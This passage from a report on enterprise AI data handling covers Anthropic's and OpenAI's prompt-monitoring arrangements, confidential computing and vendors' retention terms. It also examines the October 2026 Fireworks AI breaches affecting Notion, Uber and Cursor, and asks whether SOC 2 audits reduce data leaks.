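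Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from customers. OpenAI's preview two weeks earlier likely added to the pressure, but it probably didn't cause the change, because Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, which takes longer than two weeks. "Drops" is too strong, because prompts to covered models must still be stored somewhere for monitoring, and EFS only changes who stores them. Bonifacic (2026) used the more accurate "softens" in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, when the system became available in late November.

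EFS stores prompts and replies in the customer's own cloud account. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the transfer is complete. Automated systems look for patterns across a rolling window of traffic. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", a record without prompts or replies that the customer's security staff collect and investigate. No one at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself, so the data never leaves its environment.

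The customer can encrypt the stored material with its own key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that the customer can see each use of the key and withdraw Anthropic's access to it. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options that must each be turned on. A software vendor that answers "yes, we have EFS" hasn't said which ones it chose.

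Both systems leave the customer trusting the AI company's software. As the DeepLearning.AI article points out, that software has to unlock and read the prompts wherever they are, so a promise that employees can't see them is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. An attacker who took over the monitoring software might be able to read the prompts too. The article, which appeared before either system was available, also criticized both companies for not publishing an independent audit of their designs or their criteria for calling something unsafe. A toxicology laboratory could lose its access because of a false alert, and it would have trouble challenging a rule it can't see.

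The customer also has to pay for the storage and secure it, so an open storage bucket like the one at 302.ai would be the customer's mistake. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must also provide staff to review the alerts. A large bank already has people who do this at night, but a small college may have one security officer. The college's prompts could be safer with Anthropic than in a bucket that nobody checks.

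Anthropic's approach also has a safety weakness. Anthropic says EFS alerts go straight to the customer, whose own staff handle them. This works well against a stolen key or a misbehaving agent. But a customer that is itself behind the attack has no reason to report what it finds, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how much Anthropic would learn in that case. OpenAI receives at least a category and a severity, so it can act against a dishonest customer, but this means every customer reveals a little more to OpenAI.

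Nobody seems to have tested in court whether an AI vendor that is sued must hand over prompts kept in a customer's storage. US courts can order a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". The vendor could argue that it doesn't control the customer's storage, and its opponent could reply that the vendor's software reads that storage every day. The opponent could also subpoena the customer directly.

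### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, a customer can send a prompt to someone else's machine without having to trust the people who run it. The technique relies on processors that can set aside a protected area of memory and encrypt everything in it, so that even an administrator of the machine sees only scrambled data. The customer's software uses it as follows:

1. It asks the machine for an attestation, a statement of exactly which program is running in the protected area. The processor signs the statement with a key that the manufacturer built in.
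2. It compares the program's fingerprint, a short number calculated from the code, with that of a version the customer trusts.
3. If the two match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can decrypt it.
4. The model runs inside the protected area and sends back an encrypted reply.

An attestation identifies the program but doesn't establish that it is harmless. A program that deliberately logs every prompt still produces a valid attestation, so somebody has to read the code. The operator can also see each request's metadata, and the hardware's protections can be broken. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 read the traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered secret keys. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a dishonest data centre would have but most thieves wouldn't.

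Confidential computing doesn't by itself detect misuse, but a vendor could run its monitoring program inside the protected area and release only a label. Customers could verify which program was reading their prompts. This would meet part of the objection to PSP and EFS if the vendor published the program. But attackers could then study it too, which gives vendors a reason not to publish it.

Large cloud companies already rent out machines of this kind, some with the graphics processors that AI models need, so an institution with skilled staff can run a downloadable model on one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the use of such machines among the data arrangements in its API terms.

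| Arrangement | Where stored prompts are | What others still learn | Whom the customer must trust | Availability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSP with ZDR | Customer's own storage | OpenAI gets the category and severity of alerts | OpenAI's monitoring software, and the customer's own security staff | Listed in OpenAI's terms, for approved customers |
| EFS | Customer's own cloud account | Alerts without prompts go to the customer | Monitoring software run by Anthropic or the cloud company, and the customer's own security staff | Public beta for eligible organisations, not yet on Microsoft Foundry |
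| Confidential computing | Nowhere, unless the program saves them | Time, size and account of each request | The chip maker, whoever checked the code, and the data centre's guards | Machines for rent, mostly for downloadable models |

### Retention terms in late 2026

Most customers will never use any of these systems, so the vendor's ordinary terms matter more to them. The table gives those terms for business API customers. The Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and the OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's API documentation. The Google and Microsoft rows give the terms each company published in 2025 for its main business service, and a buyer should check them against the current terms.

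| Service | Date of terms | Default period | Exceptions | Who can get ZDR | What ZDR leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 23 November 2026 | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring. One main service, Responses, also stores replies for at least 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. Images of suspected child abuse | Customers that OpenAI approves | Batches, files, hosted agents, vector stores, fine-tuning |
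| Anthropic API, most models | 4 December 2026 | Unclear (see below) | Flagged content for up to two years. Legal duties | Organisations that arrange it with Anthropic's sales team | Batches, files, code execution, most hosted agents, the web console |
| Anthropic API, covered models | 4 December 2026 | 30 days | As above | Only organisations with EFS or Anthropic's express permission | As above, and EFS blocks new batches |
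| Google Vertex AI (Gemini models) | 2025 | Cache of up to 24 hours. Prompt logging for abuse monitoring of some customers | Prompts that use Google Search results, for 30 days | Customers who turn off the cache and, if logging applies to them, get an exemption | Answers based on Google Search |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | 2025 | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Features that store data for the customer | Customers approved for modified abuse monitoring | Files, batches and other features that store data |

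Anthropic's default retention for its ordinary models is unclear. Anthropic says it doesn't retain prompts and replies by default, except for covered models. But it also calls 30 days "standard data retention", and customers have to ask for zero data retention (ZDR), which would make little sense if Anthropic already stored nothing. It refers readers to a separate commercial policy for its standard periods. A customer who needs a definite number should get it in the contract.

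Customers can more easily make the mistake of using a feature that ZDR excludes. The sociology laboratory in the Northmere example wanted to code its interviews overnight in a batch. If it did this through Anthropic's API under an ordinary ZDR agreement, the request would go through and Anthropic would keep the batch for 29 days. OpenAI would keep the batch until somebody deleted it. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that fall outside ZDR. With EFS, the API does refuse new batches, which is inconvenient but safer.

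Small pieces of a request can remain even when a feature is eligible. When a program asks Claude to reply in a fixed format, Anthropic may keep the description of that format for up to 24 hours after its last use. Anthropic tells health-care customers to leave patient information out of these descriptions.

ZDR also covers less browser and app use. OpenAI offers zero retention on its API platform, while some organisations can set their own retention period for business data (*Business data privacy, security, and compliance*). Anthropic excludes the chat interfaces of its Team and Enterprise plans, where the organisation's settings determine how long chats are kept. When Anthropic's Compliance API, a tool for overseeing an organisation's use of Claude, captures sessions that agents ran on users' own machines, the transcripts are kept for six years unless the organisation has set a shorter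 period. The retention period an administrator sets for chats also applies to these transcripts.

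## What the Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026 showed

In October 2026, attackers twice got into the systems of Fireworks AI, an inference provider, and took AI chats that Notion says its contract barred Fireworks from keeping. Fireworks had promised not to keep prompts, and as late as June 2026 its main security pages mentioned no exception for batch files. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude those files from zero data retention (ZDR) in their terms. Fireworks also advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so the case tests how far customers can rely on such a report, as well as on a vendor's promise not to keep prompts.

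### What Fireworks advertised

Fireworks mainly runs open models, which their developers publish for anyone to use. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), investors valued the company at $17.5 billion in July, and it had more than 10,000 customers, including Notion, the coding company Cursor and the legal technology firm Harvey. Several of these customers could afford lawyers and security teams to examine a vendor.

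On 2 October 2025, a year before the breaches, Fireworks AI described itself as "SOC 2 Type II (certified)" and had three ISO certificates in progress. By 23 June 2026 it had obtained all three: ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and ISO 27701, which covers privacy. It also told customers that very few employees could access its production systems, that it logged all access to customer data, that software monitored for suspicious activity in real time, and that it checked its own vendors rigorously.

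Fireworks also promised not to log or store prompts or replies for open models unless the user explicitly opted in. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, pointed out that customers would have to check separately how Fireworks handled this data for other kinds of model.

### Two intrusions in three weeks

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. It told law enforcement and hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that steals for money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The group took account and billing information, as well as secrets (the keys and passwords that give access to other systems).

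The second intrusion began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they went through the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data. An unnamed person told Bloomberg, whose story Claims Journal carried, that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

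Three press accounts of the same Fireworks update disagree about what the attackers took in each breach. Claims Journal says they stole secrets, datasets and incomplete models in the first breach, while KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) says they stole them in the second. Greig says they took the secrets in the first and the datasets in the second. What was taken in each breach matters for judging the audit because the first involved Fireworks' own credentials, while the second began with a supplier.

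| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds somebody misusing its internal credentials |
| 23 and 24 October | Attackers enter a cloud provider, then reach Fireworks' development machines |
| 29 October | An attacker uses a credential stolen from Cursor to publish a malicious extension |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about a small stolen dataset, which turns out to hold only synthetic test data |
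| 3 and 4 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks and deletes its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the attackers may have reached customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final list of Notion data |
| 9 November | Notion contacts affected customers, and Fireworks publishes an update on both breaches |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes its account |

If the attackers took Notion's chats on 24 October, they had them for 16 days before Notion's customers learned of the breach. During that time, a user who had pasted a password into one of those chats would not have known to change it.

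### The October wave

In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), who work for the cloud security firm Wiz, counted nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October and added three more in early November. Besides Fireworks, the platforms included Railway and Zeabur, which host software for developers, and Warp, whose breach may have exposed logs from AI agents. Zeabur is shutting down because of its breach.

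Read and McCarthy found no single flaw that linked the attacks, but in every public account the attackers looked for stored environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include its keys. The attackers particularly wanted keys to AI models. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all saw signs of an "agent swarm", meaning the attackers seem to have used many AI agents at once.

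Thieves want these keys because they can sell the access, a crime known as LLMJacking. Greig cites Google's incident responders, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day at some organisations. Wiz traced two stolen corporate keys to one of the breached platforms. Somebody tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft, and later used one to make about 800,000 model calls in 30 hours.

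The people who broke into Fireworks probably wanted access to AI models, and the chats may have been a by-product. A no-retention promise gives limited protection against such attackers, because a provider needs some of its customers' keys to do its work and can't delete them after each request.

Defenders of SOC 2 can also reasonably argue that one company's carelessness is a poor explanation for a dozen companies reporting incidents within about a month. But each platform stored keys for many customers in one place, and a good audit should examine that shared weakness.

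### Notion and the Insights feature

Fireworks ran open models inside Notion's product and did classification jobs for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their teams use AI. The stolen chats came from Insights. To produce the Insights statistics, Notion stored people's conversations with its assistant and had Fireworks sort them. Fireworks could therefore have held chats from users who always picked another company's model.

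Notion estimates that the breach affected fewer than 1 per cent of its workspaces. In its security notice, Notion (2026) calls the chats from the vast majority of those workspaces "unattributable" because they had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. These chats also did not include the results of tool calls, such as pages the assistant had looked up. If the administrator with the misconduct inquiry had been affected, the thieves would have her question and the assistant's answer, but not the full minutes.

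The missing labels protect people less than it might seem, because thieves can still read a name, a client or a draft contract in the text. According to KIberblick, Notion gave workspace owners a list of the affected members and the number of items for each, so it could somehow match chats to people, presumably from its own records, which the thieves don't have. KIberblick adds that the stolen data also included material that customers had volunteered for training experiments.

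Notion acknowledges on its help page, as quoted by KIberblick, that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Notion learned this during its investigation, after the data had been taken.

Notion's customers may also have misunderstood what they had bought. Notion's ZDR commitment to Enterprise customers covers requests to model providers. KIberblick points out that it doesn't cover features such as chat history and Insights, which require Notion to store conversations. An Enterprise customer with ZDR could therefore have had chats stored at Notion, as Notion's terms allow, and a second copy at Fireworks that Notion believed did not exist.

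### Uber and the valid credentials

Attackers stole Uber records containing the names, addresses and driver's licence numbers of about 150,000 people, according to Arghire's *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports that Uber confirmed the supplier was Fireworks, cut its data connections with the company and offered the drivers free credit monitoring. Uber had found no misuse of the data at that point.

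According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber said its alerts never fired because the attackers used Fireworks' valid credentials to enter a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks. Alerts for failed logins or unknown accounts aren't triggered by valid credentials. Detecting this kind of theft requires alerts for unusual use of those credentials, such as reading far more records than usual or connecting from a network the supplier has never used.

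Bureau of AI calls the same place Uber's account with the provider. If David's description is right, the missing alert was mostly Uber's responsibility, since a company that builds an environment for a supplier is normally the one that can monitor it. If it was an account on Fireworks' platform, Fireworks would bear more of the responsibility. In either case, a promise not to store prompts would not have protected the drivers, because the attackers read records that the supplier had permission to use.

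### Cursor and the old agent traces

Cursor makes a coding tool in which AI agents write and edit programs. It shared some agent traces with Fireworks through a storage bucket and gave Fireworks a key to read them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes what happened after an attacker obtained that key.

1. The attacker copied data from the bucket. It held a limited set of traces, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their code out of training.
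2. A small number of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to redact.
3. With those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor uses. From there they reached archived source code, customer support messages, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's extension marketplace. They stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one.

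Cursor says the exposed traces came from fewer than 0.05 per cent of users outside Privacy Mode, and that fewer than 0.01 per cent of customers had API credentials exposed. These shares are small, but the attacker needed only a few working credentials. Traces from the product could give access to the company's own tools because Cursor's engineers presumably use Cursor, which would put their passwords in the same bucket as other users'.

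The traces were in Cursor's storage, so Fireworks' retention policy did not apply to them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built monitoring systems that leave prompts in storage the customer controls, but the Cursor case shows that any such arrangement is vulnerable if the key the customer issues is stolen. By 28 August 2026, Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* described a way to read some customers' buckets with short-lived tokens that change automatically, instead of a stored permanent key. Cursor had issued an access key, perhaps because its arrangement was older. A stolen short-lived token soon stops working, although an attacker inside Fireworks' systems might be able to request a new one.

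Cursor accepts part of the blame, acknowledging that the incident involved data it stored and shared, credentials it issued and systems it operates. It has since restricted where its suppliers' credentials work, when possible, and now scans more of its own data for stray secrets. Neither step depended on Fireworks, so Cursor could have taken both before the breach.

### Did zero retention cover batch files?

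Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, says zero data retention (ZDR) never covered files that customers uploaded for batch jobs. According to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026), she said the ZDR setting for business accounts does not erase existing batch files and that customers must delete them. The setting is off by default. When a customer turns it on, it blocks new batch jobs and any uploads that need storage. Fireworks says it keeps no copy once a customer deletes a file.

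Notion says its contract barred Fireworks from keeping the conversations at all. In its notice, Notion calls the Insights work "classification jobs", which companies usually run in batches, but it doesn't name the Fireworks service that did the work. Qiao's explanation applies to Notion only if that service was the batch service.

If it was, her argument has some force. A batch service has to store data, because the customer uploads a file, waits for hours and comes back to download the results. Any engineer who uses it knows this. Qiao also said that OpenAI, Amazon and Google treat batch files in a similar way, and OpenAI's terms support this. Mistral's *Zero data retention* limits the promise to requests that don't need anything stored after they finish. Notion deleted its data from Fireworks on 4 November, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

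Her argument is much weaker against what Fireworks told its customers. On 25 May 2026, Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention* page said that the Response API stored conversations by default and that all other services followed the zero-retention policy. Under that policy, Fireworks kept prompts and replies only in temporary memory, and only while it handled the request. The batch service cannot have worked that way. A customer who read the page carefully would have concluded that Fireworks removed batch files as soon as the job was done.

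Fireworks' security overview of 23 June still had no exception to zero retention. On 20 September, Fireworks AI's *Batch API* explained how to upload files of up to 80 gigabytes and download the results, but not how long either would be kept. The security overview of 19 November states that zero retention does not apply to services that need storage, including the Batch API. Fireworks therefore added the exception to the overview at some point between 23 June and 19 November, a period that includes both breaches.

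On 21 September, Fireworks AI listed the extra controls available to business accounts, such as restricting data to one region. The list did not include a zero-retention switch, but Qiao was describing one by mid-November. Fireworks may have introduced the switch and the exception together after the breaches, which would have given it an obvious reason to do so. But Fireworks doesn't always update its pages at the same time. The latest version of its training page still names only the Response API as an exception, so an omission from one page in August or September is weak evidence about the other pages.

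The timing matters less if Notion's contract has its own retention clause. A contractual ban on keeping data would bind Fireworks whatever its website said. If the contract referred to Fireworks' published policy, Fireworks' obligations could depend on which version applied when Notion uploaded the chats. Neither company has released the contract or the relevant clause.

By 22 November, Fireworks AI had paused the batch service, stopped accepting new uploads, and announced that it would permanently delete every batch file and result it still held. Its policy page of 2 December, *Zero data retention*, explicitly states the batch exception and describes the switch. This information is accurate, but it came about two months too late for anyone whose chats were in the stolen files.

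### What a competent audit would have caught

The table covers each failure separately because the case looks quite different depending on which one you consider. The codes are from the SOC 2 criteria.

| Failure | Criteria that touch it | Would a competent audit of Fireworks probably have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody misused internal credentials | CC6.2 and CC6.3 (staff access), CC7.2 (unusual activity) | Not a single theft, but possibly access that was too broad |
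| Attackers came in through a cloud provider | CC9.2 (vendors), CC6.6 (outside threats) | Probably not |
| Development machines gave access to customer data | CC6.7 (movement of information), C1.1 (identifying confidential information) | Perhaps, if the audit covered those machines |
| Fireworks kept Notion's chats | C1.2 (disposal) | Yes, if the audit covered confidentiality and the service Notion used |
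| Uber's alerts did not fire | CC7.2, in Uber's own controls | No |
| Cursor's bucket held working credentials | CC6.7 and CC9.2, in Cursor's own controls | No |

A company can pass all the usual tests of staff accounts on the day a thief steals a current employee's credential. A better test is how much one credential gives access to. Fireworks told customers that only a few employees could reach production systems. An auditor could confirm that the list was short without checking whether each person on it could get into thousands of customer accounts, though a demanding auditor would check. It is impossible to say whether that check would have stopped this attack, because Fireworks has not publicly explained how the attackers got the credentials.

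The cloud provider is harder for any audit to check, because Fireworks could probably have satisfied CC9.2 by reading and filing the provider's own SOC 2 report. Companies also often leave development machines out of the audited system because they assume those machines hold no customer data. At Fireworks, an attacker who reached the development machines got customer data, so the machines either held it or gave access to systems that did.

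An audit of Fireworks can't be expected to cover Uber's alerts or the contents of Cursor's bucket. Even an audit of Cursor would have had trouble finding passwords in the bucket. If one trace in 10,000 contained a working password, an auditor who opened 25 traces at random would have about one chance in 400 of seeing a password. Software that scans every trace could find many of the passwords, and an auditor could easily check whether Cursor ran such software on the data it shared with suppliers.

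The retained chats are the one failure that an ordinary audit should have caught easily. Fireworks publicly promised not to write prompts to permanent storage, but it also instructed customers to upload files full of prompts. An auditor with the confidentiality criteria in scope could have uploaded a test file, waited for the job to finish, and checked whether the file was still there. Even comparing the page containing the promise with the page of instructions would have raised the question of whether Fireworks kept the files.

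### What only the report can settle

Fireworks offers its audit reports to customers through an online trust centre. An outsider without the SOC 2 report can't tell whether the auditor missed a problem with deletion or wasn't asked to check it, because the public phrase "SOC 2 Type II (certified)" is consistent with both. If the audit covered confidentiality and the batch service, and the auditor found nothing wrong with deletion, then the auditor did poor work. If it covered only security, the auditor may have done everything properly, and the case is an example of the critics' complaint that an honest report can leave out deletion.

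The report would also show whether the system included the development machines, whether Fireworks carved out the cloud provider, and whether the auditor had already noted exceptions in staff access. If an earlier report noted such an exception, customers who had that report on file could have asked about it.

Any SOC 2 report that Notion, Uber and Cursor could have read before the attacks covered earlier months, and may have been entirely accurate about those months. The first report to cover October 2026 will probably come out in 2027. Fireworks will probably have to disclose the breaches in its system description, and the auditor will have to decide whether the failures justify a qualified opinion. Fireworks' security overview of 19 November, published after both breaches, still listed the SOC 2 report and all three ISO certificates.

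## Whether audited vendors leak less

Fireworks AI had a SOC 2 report and still lost customers' data, but we can't tell from one breach whether audited vendors lose data less often than others. That would require comparing many companies with and without reports, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The closest research covers other kinds of audit, or outcomes other than breaches.

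The main study of SOC audits, Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, examines which companies buy them. Schoenfeld found that about 29 per cent of S&P 500 companies had one. He collected the reports by hand because the Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't gather them. Companies that manage data for other businesses were more likely to have an audit, and having one added about $900,000 a year to what a company paid its auditor. Schoenfeld treats that fee as the least the audit can be worth, since sensible managers wouldn't pay more than they gain. But the gain may be contracts the company would otherwise lose, in which case the fee is little evidence of better security. Schoenfeld (2020) adds in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* that audit firms typically aren't liable for breaches at the companies they audit.

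### What inspecting the auditors did

The best evidence that audits can prevent breaches comes from audits of financial statements, which also test who can get into a company's systems. Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, matched 1,214 reported breaches to 524 US listed companies. Companies that choose their auditors carefully may also be more careful about security, so simply comparing companies with good and bad auditors would be misleading. Liu instead used the timing of the first inspections of audit firms by the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The companies did not choose this timing, and it varied between audit firms. She compared clients of firms that had already been inspected with clients of firms that had not.

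After the first inspection, a client's chance of a breach in any year fell by 0.4 percentage points, or about a fifth, which means one fewer breach a year for every 250 clients. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. A second test makes the result more believable. When one client of an audit firm had a breach, the firm's other clients went on to have fewer, though the drop took at least two years to appear. The final version, Liu (2025), appeared in *Management Science*.

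Every company in the main comparison had an auditor for the whole study period, during which a regulator began to check the auditors' work. Defenders of SOC 2 can cite the study as evidence that better audits mean fewer breaches, although no body like the PCAOB inspects SOC 2 auditors. The study is also less informative about theft than its title suggests, since hacking and malware by outsiders made up only a quarter of the breaches. The rest were incidents such as lost laptops and files sent to the wrong person.

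### Certificates and certifiers' figures

The evidence on ISO 27001 is weaker. PECB, which published *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*, is itself a certifier, and the result in the title could be due to chance. If one large company in 20 held the certificate and it had no effect, a list of 20 breached companies would include no certificate holders about 36 per cent of the time.

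In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. Pandey identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas that matter most for prevention. But every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the sample can't show how often certified organisations avoid one.

HITRUST, which sells a certificate that competes with SOC 2, reports that 0.38 per cent of the environments it certified had a reported breach in 2025. The yearly figure for listed companies in Liu's data was about 1.2 per cent, but the two aren't comparable, because a certified environment may be one product of a large company and Liu's data stop in 2016. The difference therefore doesn't show how many breaches certification prevents. HITRUST's *The Assurance Gap* gives no breach rate for similar environments without the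 certificate.

*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examined 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a British security certificate, and found that share prices systematically reacted positively. The reaction reflects what investors expected at the time of the award, which may have been new business as much as fewer breaches.

### How often SOC audits are faulty

AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025) shows how often peer reviewers found that an auditor had materially departed from professional standards in an engagement.

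| Year | SOC reports reviewed | Faulty | Faulty share | Faulty share of financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 214 | 15 | 7% | 23% |
| 2023 | 236 | 37 | 16% | 19% |
| 2024 | 216 | 41 | 19% | 18% |

By 2024, SOC reports and financial audits had about the same rate of faults, which fits the defenders' comparison of the two. The rise since 2022 is too large to be chance, but reviewers may have become stricter or picked riskier files. The figures also mix SOC 2 with SOC 1. A faulty audit can still reach the right conclusion, for example if the auditor did the tests but didn't document them.

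The true share of faulty SOC reports could be higher, because reviewers miss some faults. From 2022 to 2024, specialists re-checked a selection of engagements and judged 88 faulty, but the original reviewers had caught only 52 of those. Most of the re-checked work was on pension plans and government money, so the miss rate for SOC reports may be different. If it were the same, about 32 per cent of the SOC reports in the 2024 reviews would have been faulty. The figures also leave out firms that never enrol, whose work may be the worst. AICPA's *2025 Annual Report on Oversight* (2026) extends the oversight programme's reporting by a year.

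### What insurers know

Cyber insurers should have the best data, because they know which customers filed claims and what security those customers said they had. They publish little of it, and apparently nothing that separates policyholders with a SOC 2 report from the rest.

A 2023 analysis by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan does cover individual controls, comparing companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, helped much less, and worked well only when it covered all remote access and all administrators' accounts. The analysis relied on companies' descriptions of their own security. Companies that harden their systems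 probably do other things well too, so the controls may explain only part of the difference.

A buyer often can't tell from a SOC 2 report whether a vendor has such a control. HITRUST examined 103 reports from 37 audit firms. Of these, 77 per cent listed multi-factor authentication for remote access, but only 24 per cent listed it for both remote access and privileged (administrator) accounts. None listed offline or unalterable backups, which let a company recover from ransomware. HITRUST benefits if SOC 2 looks weak, but it concedes that vendors may have controls that their reports don't mention.

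### Why the comparison is hard

Companies with more data worth stealing are more likely to buy an audit. Suppose that companies with valuable data buy audits, which cut their yearly risk of a breach from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose also that companies with little worth stealing don't buy audits and have a yearly risk of 1 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that audited companies had breaches at twice the rate of the others, even though the audits had reduced their risk.

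The error can also make audits look more effective than they are. If careful companies are more likely to seek an audit, audited companies will have fewer breaches even if the audit adds nothing. Companies also often spend more on security after an attack, so a breach may have led to the audit. A researcher who knows only that a company had a breach and has a report can't tell which came first.

Audited companies may also notice more thefts, because they usually have to keep records of access and watch for unusual activity. If two groups of vendors each suffer ten thefts, and the audited group notices and discloses eight while the other discloses four, the audited group looks twice as bad. Without Dragos's warning, the three hacked hosting providers would have counted as unbreached. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates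 that the true number of breaches is between 3 and 30 times the reported number. With so many breaches unreported, a difference in reporting could easily hide a difference in security.

Liu partly got around this by using identity theft complaints, which people file with the Federal Trade Commission and companies can't easily suppress. The results of her simpler comparisons also held in that data. There is no similar record for stolen prompts. A chemist whose unpublished synthesis was in a stolen prompt may never find out, because nothing alerts them the way a charge alerts a person whose credit card is misused.

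Finally, the reports are confidential, so a researcher can see which vendors advertise a SOC 2 report on their websites but not which services the auditors examined. If thieves stole data from a storage bucket that the audit didn't cover, the researcher would still record a breach at an audited company, which would wrongly count as evidence against SOC 2.

### Reading reports instead of counting badges

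Without breach data, a buyer can still work out how much a report should change their mind about a vendor. In an invented example, half of 1,000 vendors are careful with customers' data and half are careless. A clean report is fairly easy to get, so 80 per cent of the careful vendors and 60 per cent of the careless ones have one. A report that covers the right systems in detail is harder to get, so only 60 per cent of the careful vendors and 15 per cent of the careless ones have one.

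| What the buyer sees | Careful vendors that have it | Careless vendors that have it | Chance that such a vendor is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any clean report | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 400 ÷ 700 = 57% |
| A detailed report on the right systems | 300 of 500 | 75 of 500 | 300 ÷ 375 = 80% |

Without any evidence, the buyer has a 50 per cent chance of picking a careful vendor. Choosing a vendor with a badge raises that chance only to 57 per cent, because careless vendors have badges almost as often as careful ones. Choosing one with a detailed report raises it to 80 per cent, because careful vendors are four times as likely as careless ones to have such a report, although fewer careful vendors have the report than the badge.

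Buyers learn more from the absence of a clean report than from its presence. Of the 300 vendors without one, 100 are careful and 200 are careless, so such a vendor has a 33 per cent chance of being careful. Buyers are therefore sensible to require a clean report as a minimum, but they would learn much more by reading it.

Each badge with the same 80 and 60 per cent rates multiplies the odds that a vendor is careful by 4/3, so a buyer starting from even odds would need five badges to do better than one detailed report. Fireworks AI had four, counting its ISO certificates, which would give a 76 per cent chance that it is careful. Even this figure is too high, because it treats each badge as independent evidence. In practice a company can use the same policies, screenshots and software for all of them, so an error that gets past one auditor may get past the others.

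All 103 reports in HITRUST's sample had clean opinions, which suggests that the opinion itself distinguishes between vendors even less than in the example. CBIZ's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting* reports that 10.9 per cent of opinions in the 2024 SOC Benchmark Study were qualified. If HITRUST had drawn its reports at random from a pool with that rate, the chance of finding no qualified opinions would be about one in 145,000. The benchmark study included some SOC 1 reports, which may explain part of the gap. Vendors with a qualified report may also avoid showing it to anyone, in which case buyers would see mostly clean opinions even if qualified ones were common.

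In HITRUST's sample, 40 per cent of reports contained at least one exception, and those reports averaged 3.6 exceptions each. Only four reports covered all five SOC 2 categories. About 80 per cent of the companies relied on at least one subservice organisation, and all of those companies excluded the suppliers' controls from the audit.

A detailed report helps identify careful vendors only if careless ones find it hard to get one. If software could write a convincing detailed report for any customer, and the share of careless vendors with one rose from 15 to 45 per cent, the chance that a vendor with a detailed report is careful would fall back to 57 per cent. The accusations against Delve, which it denies, are about reports with identical test results. The details that deserve the most weight are therefore those that would be hard to invent without doing the work, such as how many accounts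 the auditor tested, which ones failed, and what the vendor's deletion job left behind.

### Data that would settle the question

A proper study would need a register of SOC 2 reports that listed each vendor's auditor, audit period, exceptions, and the services and categories covered. Researchers would have to match the register to dated breaches and know which system each intruder entered. They could then compare leaks from audited and unaudited systems at the same company, which would control for many differences between companies.

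The study would also have to be large, because breaches are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of unaudited vendors have a breach each year. Researchers would then need to follow about 2,300 vendors in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the risk, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If audits cut the risk by only a fifth, as inspections did in Liu's study, they would need about 17,000 in each group. Probably only a large insurer, or several insurers together, could gather that many.

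Researchers could plant canary tokens, the fake secrets that Dragos hid in its prompts, at vendors with and without particular kinds of audit. They would then not have to rely on vendors to notice and admit thefts. They might also repeat Liu's method with SOC 2, since different audit firms have their peer reviews in different years. If the AICPA published the SOC 2 results of these reviews separately, with the date of each review, researchers could check whether an audit firm's clients had fewer breaches after its review.

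## Whether vendors put customer data to other uses

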